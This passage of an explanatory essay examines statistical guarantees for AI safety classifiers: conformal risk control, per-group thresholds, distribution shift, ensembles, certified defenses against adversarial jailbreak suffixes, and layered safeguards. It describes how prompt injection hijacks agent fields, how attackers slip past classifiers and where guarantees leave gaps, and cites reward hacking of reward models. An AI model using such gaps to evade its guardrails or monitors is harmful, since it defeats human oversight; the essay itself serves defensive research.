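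True miss rates vary more, relative to the target, when the target is very small. Suppose many deployers each label 2,000 exchanges and allow one miss, as in the example. If their classifiers' scores have no ties and harmful exchanges are common enough for the threshold to matter, about 41% of these deployers will have a true miss rate above the 0.1% target, and one in 20 will have a rate above 0.24%. Deployers with lower rates bring the average down to the target, but that average gives a regulator little assurance about any particular company.

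A deployer can set a stricter standard by requiring the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate to be below the target. With no misses, the rule of three gives the sample sizes in the table's last column, which are about three times those for the average guarantee. With one miss, a target of 0.1% takes about 4,740 labelled exchanges, compared with 2,000 for the average guarantee.

### All traffic or only harmful exchanges?

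So far the rate has been misses as a share of all exchanges, which makes the guarantee very easy to satisfy when harm is rare. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 2,000 will contain no more than one harmful exchange about 98% of the time. The method allows one miss, so it will nearly always set the threshold so high that the system blocks nothing. This still meets the target of 0.1%, because the rate of harm without any classifier is only 0.01%.

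The alternative is to limit the share of harmful exchanges that get through. The deployer uses the same formula but puts only harmful exchanges in the labelled set. A guarantee of missing at most 1% then requires at least 99 harmful exchanges. If one in 10,000 exchanges is harmful, the deployer would have to look through about a million exchanges from ordinary use to find that many. Most developers would instead write the harmful examples or take them from red teaming, and the guarantee would then apply to harmful exchanges of that kind.

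A limit on the share of harmful exchanges missed does not depend on how many attackers there are. If a classifier misses 10% of harmful exchanges and one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, then one in 100,000 is a miss. If harmful exchanges become 100 times as common but are otherwise the same, the classifier still misses 10% of them, but now one exchange in 1,000 is a miss. A company worried about weapons would want to limit the share missed, because that gives some indication of an attacker's chance of getting past the classifier. The rate of misses over all traffic is more useful for estimating total damage.

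Evaluating agents that often stop to ask for permission requires a third figure, the share of completed actions that are harmful. *CORA*, the paper on phone agents, describes its 1% budget as a limit on harmful autonomous actions, but its formula divides the number of harmful actions carried out by the number the agent proposes, including those the safeguard stops. An agent that proposes 1,000 actions and carries out 200, 10 of them harmful, is within the budget, although 5% of the actions it carried out were harmful.

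*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* measures harm by the share of attacks missed. Its guardrails are general-purpose language models instructed to reply "block" or "allow". They give no score, so there is no threshold to adjust, and the researchers vary the instructions instead. Their simpler method generates 20 sets of instructions, tests each on a held-out sample, discards any whose upper limit on the share of missed attacks is above the target, and keeps the one that lets the most harmless inputs through. With 20 candidates, one could pass by luck, so the method divides the permitted 10% chance of error among them and tests each at 0.5%.

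The targets were 10%, 20% and 30% of attacks missed. The simpler method found no acceptable instructions in four of 12 tests on prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into text a model reads. A second method, which rewrites the instructions in response to earlier results, succeeded in all 12. With GPT-5.4 mini as the guardrail and attacks hidden in outside documents, the second method's instructions for the 10% target missed 1% of new attacks and allowed 78% of harmless inputs. Its instructions for the 30% target missed 18% and allowed 89%. Every certified guardrail stayed within its target on new data, but even the strictest target would let up to one attack in ten through.

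### Groups and single requests

A low average rate of harm still allows a high rate in a small group of requests. If chemistry requests are 1% of traffic and the classifier misses harmful answers in at most 0.1% of all exchanges, as many as 10% of the chemistry requests could end in a harmful answer. In general, the upper limit on a group's rate of harm is the overall target divided by the group's share of traffic.

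In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in AI agents that send emails and make payments. An agent fills in several fields for each action, such as a recipient and a message. Text from an incoming email may shape the message, but it should never change who receives a payment. In one benchmark, a single threshold with a target of 10% kept the overall rate of hijacked fields at 2.9%, but it let through every attacked field that named a recipient or other target.

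The remedy is to give each group its own labelled set and threshold. With a target of 1%, separate thresholds kept the rate for recipients and other targets between 0.0% and 0.3% across six language models, while a single threshold let it reach 21.2% under one of the rules the researchers tried. The price was high. When the system rejected every action with a flagged field, agents completed 9.9% of their tasks, compared with 27.4% under a single threshold and 35.1% with no defense. (The researchers replayed recorded sessions, so the agents had no chance to try something else after a rejection.)

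The method also can't guarantee a low rate for a group with few labelled examples. With n examples, the lowest rate it can guarantee is 1/(n+1). Passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in any of the labelled sets, and for one model the lowest rate the method could guarantee for them averaged 63.6%. Rahman and colleagues had to pool credentials with other sensitive fields, which gives a guarantee for the pool but a much weaker one for credentials.

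By the same formula, the method cannot protect against one particular request. If a deployer treats the question about purifying a chemical as its own group and the labelled set contains no copy of it, n is 0 and the lowest possible bound on the rate of harm is 1/1, or 100%. The deployer can do better only by assuming that the request resembles others in the sample, and the theorem does not justify that assumption.

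### Who decides what counts as harmful?

The formula assumes that the labels are correct. Suppose 1% of exchanges are harmful and the model that labels them misses a fifth of these. Then 0.2% of traffic is harmful but labelled harmless, and a guarantee of 0.1% allows a true rate of up to 0.3%. The classifier is also likely to pass the exchanges that the labelling model missed, especially if it was trained on that model's labels.

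The judge's false alarms also make the method unusable at low targets. CalibEval, the judge from the ProbGuard experiment, labelled 5.8% of safe answers unsafe. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 116 of 2,000 harmless exchanges. To meet a target of 0.1%, the threshold could let through only one of those 116. If the classifier scores them like other harmless exchanges, the system would have to block around 98% of harmless traffic. Human review of everything the judge flags would correct the false alarms, but it would not find the harm that the judge missed.

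The dependence on labels is most extreme in *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, October 2026), which pairs the guarded model with an existing classifier such as Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma. The classifier checks the answer each time the model completes a claim, roughly a sentence. If the text looks unsafe, the system deletes the latest claim and has the model write it again. If the model gets stuck, the system slightly alters the model's stored calculations to produce something different.

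To certify the result, the researchers run the whole system on N sample requests and average the classifier's "unsafe" scores for the finished answers. They then calculate an upper limit on the true average that holds with a chosen confidence, using the smaller of two standard limits. When the observed average is zero, one of these is the rule of three from the previous section. The proof limits only the average, although the theorem reads as if it limited the risk of an individual answer. An average of 0.05 could mean a score of 0.05 on every answer, or a score of 1 on one answer in 20 and 0 on the rest.

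Kang and colleagues tested the system on two collections of harmful requests, with attack text added to get past the model's refusals. The average score stayed below the calculated limit, and in a separate test of different settings it stayed below a target of 0.10. Rewriting claims gave lower scores than five other ways of generating answers. It took about 7 seconds per request, or under 5 when the system reused earlier calculations, compared with more than 40 seconds for writing ten answers and keeping the safest.

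But "risk" here means the classifier's score, so a dangerous answer counts as safe in the certificate if Llama Guard rates it safe. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends heavily on the classifier's quality.

Rewriting could make this problem worse. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, their basic procedure gives the same mix of answers as discarding every flagged draft and starting again. Suppose that for one request, 90% of drafts are harmful and the classifier flags them, 8% are harmful and it misses them, and 2% are harmless. Blocking flagged drafts would give a harmful answer 8% of the time, while rewriting until a draft passes would give one 80% of the time, because 8 of every 10 drafts that pass are harmful. The certified risk could be close to zero in both cases. A deployer could find the problem by having people, or at least a different classifier,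 label a sample of the final answers.

### Advice instead of a block

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, offer a guarantee for a classifier that does not block requests. The classifier labels a request and writes a one- or two-sentence explanation of the concern. The system adds this explanation to the request, and the guarded model decides how to answer. The aim is to avoid refusing acceptable requests that only look risky, such as a factual question about reproductive health.

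This raises the worry that the guarded model will ignore the advice. An appendix to the April 2026 paper limits the extra risk:

risk with advice ≤ risk with blocking + b + √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

Here b is the share of N flagged test requests that the guarded model answered unsafely despite the advice, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. If the model answered none of 5,000 flagged requests unsafely, the extra risk would be at most 1.9% with 95% confidence. This formula is a poor choice for rare events, since the rule of three gives a bound of 0.06% from the same data. Reducing the formula's square-root term to 0.1% would take about 1.8 million flagged requests.

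The larger gap is the first term on the right. Requests that the classifier fails to flag are equally dangerous with advice or with blocking, so they cancel out of the comparison and the guarantee does not limit them. In the paper's tests, the classifier caught 86% of harmful requests, leaving 14% outside the guarantee. The size of this gap depends on the test as well as the classifier. Llama Guard 4 caught 94% of the same harmful requests but only 69% of harmful examples in Meta's own test.

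Huang and colleagues state the result for every request, but b is an average over many requests. If one request in 1,000 is of a kind for which the guarded model always ignores the advice, the extra risk for that kind is 100%. They also show that the extra risk is exactly zero if the system forces the model to refuse whenever the classifier flags a request, but such a system is an ordinary blocking classifier and makes the same unnecessary refusals.

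### Targets that no threshold can reach

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out when these methods must fail. The June 2026 paper covers systems that either give an answer or withhold it, and it limits the share of errors among the answers given. Its tasks are ordinary, such as finding names in a text and answering factual questions, but the same arithmetic applies to harmful answers.

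Suppose a model gets 240 of 1,000 answers wrong and the target is 10%. Even a perfect classifier that withheld only wrong answers would have to withhold 156 of them, leaving 84 errors among 844 answers. The general rule is

share withheld ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

where μ is the error rate with nothing withheld. No statistical technique or extra data can get below this minimum. A real classifier has to withhold more, because it sometimes ranks a wrong answer above a right one.

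Kotte tried 716 combinations of language model, dataset, score and target, with targets of 20% or less. The most successful of three methods certified 80 of them (11%), and none of the 80 exceeded its target in the main test. The formula predicts most of the failures to certify, since the models were wrong between a third and four fifths of the time on seven of the eight datasets.

The minimum blocking rate is easy to meet for a chatbot with rare harmful exchanges. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and the target is one in a million, the system has to block at least 99 exchanges in a million. It is harder to find those 99 without blocking a large share of harmless requests, and to label enough exchanges to prove that the system meets the target. The minimum matters more on a service under heavy attack. If 90% of requests were harmful, meeting a target of 0.1% would mean blocking about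 90% of traffic.

### When the traffic changes

Every guarantee so far assumes that future exchanges resemble the labelled ones. Rahman and colleagues show that when they don't, the rate of harm can exceed the target by at most the total variation distance between old and new traffic. That distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. If 0.5% of exchanges become attacks of a kind absent from the labelled set, the distance is at most 0.5%, and a guarantee of 0.1% weakens to 0.6%.

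After the same change, a guarantee about the share of harmful exchanges missed is almost useless. If one exchange in 10,000 was harmful before, about 98% of harmful exchanges are now of the new kind. The classifier might miss all of them, so the limit on the share missed rises to nearly 100%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a deployer who knows how the mix of exchanges has changed can correct for it by weighting the labelled exchanges. For example, if chemistry questions become twice as common at exam time, each labelled chemistry question counts double. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of exchange that is missing from the sample.

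Resetting thresholds with labelled examples of new attacks can reduce harm, but it can also make the system interfere with many more harmless fields. In one experiment, Rahman and colleagues changed the attacks so that the attacker's text no longer appeared word for word. With a fixed threshold chosen on the old attacks, hijacked values that got through made up 4.8% of all recipient and other target fields on average and 60% in the worst case, against a target of 2%. With separate thresholds set on labelled examples of the new attacks, the rate fell to 0.04%, but the system interfered with 84% of harmless fields because its score barely distinguished them from the new attacks.

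Continuously adjusting the threshold did not prevent these lapses in Kotte's tests. Kotte chose a threshold on one dataset and used it on another, in 16 runs with a target error rate of 10%. A fixed threshold exceeded the target in 14 runs, and so did a threshold adjusted after every answer, at every speed of adjustment tried. The models were wrong on at least 40% of the new questions, so any method would have had to withhold at least a third of the answers to meet the target.

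Kotte proves that no method can keep giving answers and still guarantee the target if the system learns whether an answer was wrong only after giving it and the questions can change in any way at any time. The system learns nothing from withheld answers, so it can discover a change for the worse only by giving bad answers. A monitor that also received the correct labels for withheld answers stayed within the target in all 16 runs. On easier data, it still gave 65% to 97% of its answers.

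For a guardrail classifier, that monitor would need reviewers who keep labelling both blocked and passed exchanges. Companies can do this for a sample of their traffic, but the guarantee would depend on how quickly the labels arrive. If reviewers took a week, someone could use a new jailbreak for that week before the threshold moved.

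## What would it take to bound the harm from each request, under attack?

An average guarantee weakens when attackers send requests unlike the labelled ones, and it never covers any particular request. To get a harm bound for each request out of a classifier like Llama Guard or Anthropic's exchange classifier, a developer would have to add four things:

- a defined harmful event, and a way to get from the classifier's label to the probability of that event
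- several rival theories of how requests lead to harm, each with a weight for how plausible it is
- a reason to trust the result on inputs that somebody has chosen to fool the classifier
- enough precision to stay within the risk limit without refusing a large share of harmless requests

### From forbidden text to injury

A classifier labels text. To bound the harm from a request, the developer also needs to know how much the text would help someone cause harm, and how often people with that help go on to injure anyone.

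To estimate the value of the help, a developer could start from Sharma and colleagues' model of a project with N steps, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of a fully detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets half the detail. The earlier calculation treated half the detail as useless. In the full model, an attacker completes a step with a probability of 95% given full detail and 50% given half. The chance of completing one step is then

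0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

and the chance of completing all N steps is 0.77^N, compared with 0.95^N for an unrestricted model.

| Steps | No classifiers | Classifiers, independent steps | Classifiers, same level of detail at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 27% | 48% |
| 10 | 60% | 7.3% | 36% |
| 20 | 36% | 0.54% | 22% |

Sharma and colleagues think the 60% is too high for a typical attacker, but assuming independent steps can make long projects look much safer than they are. The last column keeps the same 60% and 40% but assumes that an attacker's jailbreak gives the same level of detail at every step, either full or half, which is closer to how a universal jailbreak works. The chance of completing 20 steps is then about 40 times higher.

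Retries can matter even more. If an attacker could detect each failed step and make one more independent attempt at it, the chance of completing 20 steps would rise from 0.54% to 34%. The model shows why long projects are easier to disrupt than short ones, but its results are not upper limits on an attacker's chance of success.

To get from help to injury, Clymer and colleagues measure safeguards by the time they cost an attacker. Suppose a novice with an unrestricted model would send five useful requests a day, or 100 in 20 days. If getting past the safeguards for those 100 requests takes another 60 days, the novice needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success. The safeguards reduce harm to the extent that people give up before then. The expected damage follows from

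expected damage per year = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

where the average allows for how long different people are willing to keep trying. Subtracting the same figure for a world without the AI system gives the damage the system adds. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, such as that novices would send the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, but they think a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution.

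Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break the chain into more parts. For each scenario, such as a criminal group attacking a hospital's computers, they estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. Historical records help to set these figures for a world without AI. Experts then estimate how the figures would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and combines them into a distribution of annual damage.

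This method improves on the N-step model because it gives each step its own probability and can represent a common cause, such as an attacker's skill, that affects several steps. It still leaves out some connections, such as the possibility that a higher chance of success would attract more attackers.

The method's output could support a claim such as "we are 90% confident that annual damage will stay below $1 billion", but that confidence is only as reliable as the experts' judgment. In one check, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had replaced with false ones, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was a single expert in a field with many past incidents to learn from. Murray and colleagues also warn that their ranges describe uncertainty about average values, so the ranges probably underestimate total damage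 when most of it comes from a few extreme events, the kind that weapons classifiers are meant to prevent.

A developer can therefore define the event and estimate how many to expect in a year, but must still divide that total among requests. If a billion chemistry questions a year were expected to lead to 0.001 attacks, the average risk would be one in a trillion per question. Nearly all of that risk would come from a few people with bad intentions, and the average does not help identify them.

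### Rival theories instead of one score

A harm bound comes from the most pessimistic theory that the evidence leaves plausible, so a single score is not enough. The closest thing a developer could easily build today is an ensemble, a group of classifiers that all judge the same exchange. The developer would weight each classifier by how well it predicts labelled cases, drop the implausible ones, and block the exchange if the highest remaining score exceeds the limit.

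Suppose five classifiers give the chemistry request scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.40, and the limit is 0.20. The average is about 0.11, so a system that averages would let the request through, while a system that uses the highest score would block it. An attacker would have to fool all five classifiers to get past the system that uses the highest score, instead of just lowering the average.

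The weights are a problem, though, because almost all the weight goes to one classifier. Under Bayes' rule, a classifier's weight depends on the probability it gave to all the labels together. If one classifier's average logarithmic penalty is worse than another's by 0.01 per exchange, then after 10,000 exchanges its weight is smaller by a factor of e^100, or about 10⁴³. The pessimistic classifier therefore loses nearly all its influence for being slightly less accurate. This would be fine if the top classifier were the true theory, but it is only the best of five approximations. The developer could flatten the weights to keep more classifiers in, but the theorem's confidence level would then no longer apply.

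Researchers often train several networks on the same data from different random starting points instead of estimating a posterior over the weights directly. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) explains that the networks act as samples from a posterior, so their disagreement measures how uncertain they should be. But the paper argues that this measured uncertainty collapses in large models, which include most of today's guardrail classifiers. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensemble as a Gaussian Process Approximate Posterior*, point out that the disagreement comes from uncontrolled randomness. They add an explicit prior and train the networks to disagree by a suitable amount, which takes little extra computation and brings the ensemble closer to a real posterior, though it remains an approximation.

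The best evidence on how ensembles behave under attack comes from reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. The language model is trained to get high scores, so it tends to find the reward model's errors, much as an attacker looks for a classifier's. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that using several reward models reduces this exploitation but does not eliminate it, because all of them share some errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) found that ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the first, general stage of training) than when they differed only in fine-tuning. It also cites Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error. They attributed this partly to the members all starting from the same language model.

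Taking the most pessimistic score cannot correct an error that every member makes. Ten copies of Llama Guard fine-tuned on the same examples would amount to little more than one theory. They would also all predict whether the text breaks a policy, not whether the user is a teacher or a poisoner.

A better set of theories would differ on who asks such questions, what they already know, and how hard the remaining steps are. A team of experts could write down a few dozen, and a language model could estimate the probability of harm under each one. That seems feasible as an experiment. But the 2024 theorem depends on the true theory being among them, and nobody could be sure that it was.

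### Inputs chosen to fool the classifier

A bound is little use if an attacker can lower it by changing a few words. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proved that a filter can resist one kind of attack, in which the attacker leaves a harmful request intact and adds a limited number of tokens. Their method, erase-and-check, runs an ordinary filter on the prompt and on shortened copies of it, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

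Suppose an attacker adds 15 tokens to the end of a request, and the method erases up to 20 tokens from the end, one at a time. After 15 erasures, the filter reads exactly the original request. If the filter would have flagged the original, the method blocks the altered prompt too, whatever the 15 tokens were. So for any addition of up to 20 tokens,

share of altered requests blocked ≥ share of original requests the filter flags

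A developer can measure the right-hand side without running any attacks. A filter based on Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests, so the method is certain to block at least 92% of their altered versions. A filter based on DistilBERT, a much smaller model, flagged all 120 of its test requests, but by the rule of three it could still miss up to 2.5% of similar requests.

The amount of computation depends on where an attacker can add tokens. If up to six tokens in a 30-token prompt may have been added, the filter must check seven versions of the prompt when the additions are all at the end, and 166 when they form one block anywhere in it. If they can be scattered, it must check up to 768,212. In tests with DistilBERT, the average time per prompt was 0.32 seconds for up to two scattered tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six. Kumar and colleagues also tried faster methods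 that check only some of the shortened versions. One of them detected over 90% of a known type of automated attack in less than 0.03 seconds, but without the guarantee.

Erase-and-check also blocks a prompt if the filter wrongly flags even one shortened copy. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, it blocked about 3% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 2% with DistilBERT. The lower rate is still 40 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's probe-based system would refuse, although a better filter would presumably also reduce these wrongful blocks.

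The larger limitation is that the proof does not cover an attacker who rewords the request. Kumar and colleagues left that to future work, and later research has only partly extended the guarantees. SmoothLLM, another defense, randomly changes characters in copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its guarantee holds only if an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this is rarely true, because attacks become less successful gradually. It replaces this condition with the more realistic assumption that attacks fail with at least a certain probability. But developers have to estimate that probability from known attacks, and a new attack may behave differently.

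Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, randomly remove parts of the user's text while keeping the system's instructions intact. Their guarantee covers every prompt that differs from the original by at most a certain number of tokens. On Llama 3, the defense cut the success rate of one family of automated attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for methods that alter characters. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyzes defenses that randomly alter prompts more generally. But the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of what an attacker can do, since a person can ask for the same thing in entirely different words.

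There may also be limits that no certificate can overcome. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, any prompt filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic puzzles take a fixed amount of computation to solve, so the model has time to read a hidden message and the filter does not. They concede that the model they construct may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them.

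They also prove a result about filters that read answers, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It applies when the harm in an answer is hard to recognize, as it might be in a long business plan. Instructions that an expert would immediately recognize as dangerous are easier to filter. Anthropic's probe also has an advantage over the filters in these proofs, because it reads the guarded model's activations after the model has interpreted the prompt.

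Ball and colleagues also object to Bengio's plan for a guardrail. If the guardrail has to be as capable as the system it checks, they ask, why not use it alone and discard the untrusted system? One answer is that Bengio's predictor is designed to have no goals, while many customers want an agent that acts for them. But a company would then have to run two highly capable systems instead of one, whereas a classifier adds only about 1% to the computing cost.

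### An acceptable number of refusals

A guardrail can easily keep the risk low by refusing everything, as the most cautious ones in the exploding-bandit experiment nearly did. The chemistry request has the same problem, because its 90% bound would apply to everyone who asks it.

Checking users' identities could lower some bounds. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper runs such checks, mainly to stop banned people from opening new accounts. Even if most anonymous requests came from a group collecting instructions, a request from a verified hospital laboratory could carry little risk. Anonymous users, including students and others with good reasons to ask, would still get most of the refusals.

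*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that guardrails cannot avoid errors under certain policies. If a language model can write text of any length, a guardrail can block every forbidden answer and allow every permitted one only if some algorithm can always decide whether an answer is forbidden. Where no such algorithm exists, a guardrail that blocks every forbidden answer must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The theorem does not show how often a real guardrail would make errors. It also matters less for a chatbot with a maximum answer length, because a finite list could in principle classify every possible answer. A harm bound also does not require a perfect guardrail, since it allows a small remaining risk.

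Refusing a request can also cause harm. For example, a parent whose child has swallowed a cleaning product needs an immediate answer about toxic chemicals. Bengio and colleagues (2026) say that the guardrail's threshold needs a separate analysis when withholding an answer is itself risky. A developer could then no longer treat refusal as the safe default and would have to estimate the harm from refusing as well as from answering.

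### Are bounds necessary?

Some researchers think that several imperfect safeguards can be enough. Sharma and colleagues compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the next slice may cover. Clymer and colleagues turn this idea into a detailed plan, in which the developer bans accounts that repeatedly make suspicious requests, pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market if a novice could afford them. The developer also retrains the classifiers every 24 hours. Red teamers keep attacking the system after release, and if the estimated risk is on track to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to fix the problem or restrict access.

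Clymer and colleagues tested the one-month deadline in a simulation where a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. The risk took three months to exceed the limit, because novices need a long time to complete a dangerous project. A developer who responded within a month would therefore act in time, without having to calculate the probability of harm from any single request. A month also seems realistic for a reported jailbreak, since Anthropic took about three weeks to bring Fable 5 back with a new classifier.

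But the three months come from example settings in what Clymer and colleagues call a toy model. They say their argument is hard to make where a few requests could cause great harm, and they leave open what to do about harm that takes only days. The plan also depends on noticing failures, but an attacker may keep a jailbreak secret, and Anthropic's classifiers were off for contractors for about 11 months before the company corrected the setting.

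Bengio and colleagues would rather build quantitative safety guarantees into powerful AI systems than rely on testing. Other industries already have numerical standards. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator, which requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They add that numbers make errors easier to find. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage that doesn't happen, people know the model needs correcting, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to refute.

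The argument for guarantees is strongest where the first failure could be irreversible, because a patch would come too late. However, the comparison with aviation makes guarantees look easier to achieve than they are, since passengers do not normally spend thousands of hours looking for a way to make an engine fail, as attackers may do with a chatbot. Nobody can yet compute a useful harm bound for a chatbot's answers, so a law that required one would in effect ban chatbots. A ban might be justified for some capabilities, but its supporters should argue for it openly.

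Like Bengio and colleagues, Clymer and colleagues want a cautious numerical estimate of the total risk, but they accept one that depends on expert judgment and quick repairs, while Bengio and colleagues want a limit that follows from a theorem. For harmful projects that take months and dozens of detailed answers, the layered approach is reasonable if the developer can show that it finds new jailbreaks within weeks. If a handful of answers could lead to a catastrophe within days, repairs would come too late. Until somebody can compute a bound for such cases, it is safer to limit access to people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked, or not to release the capability.
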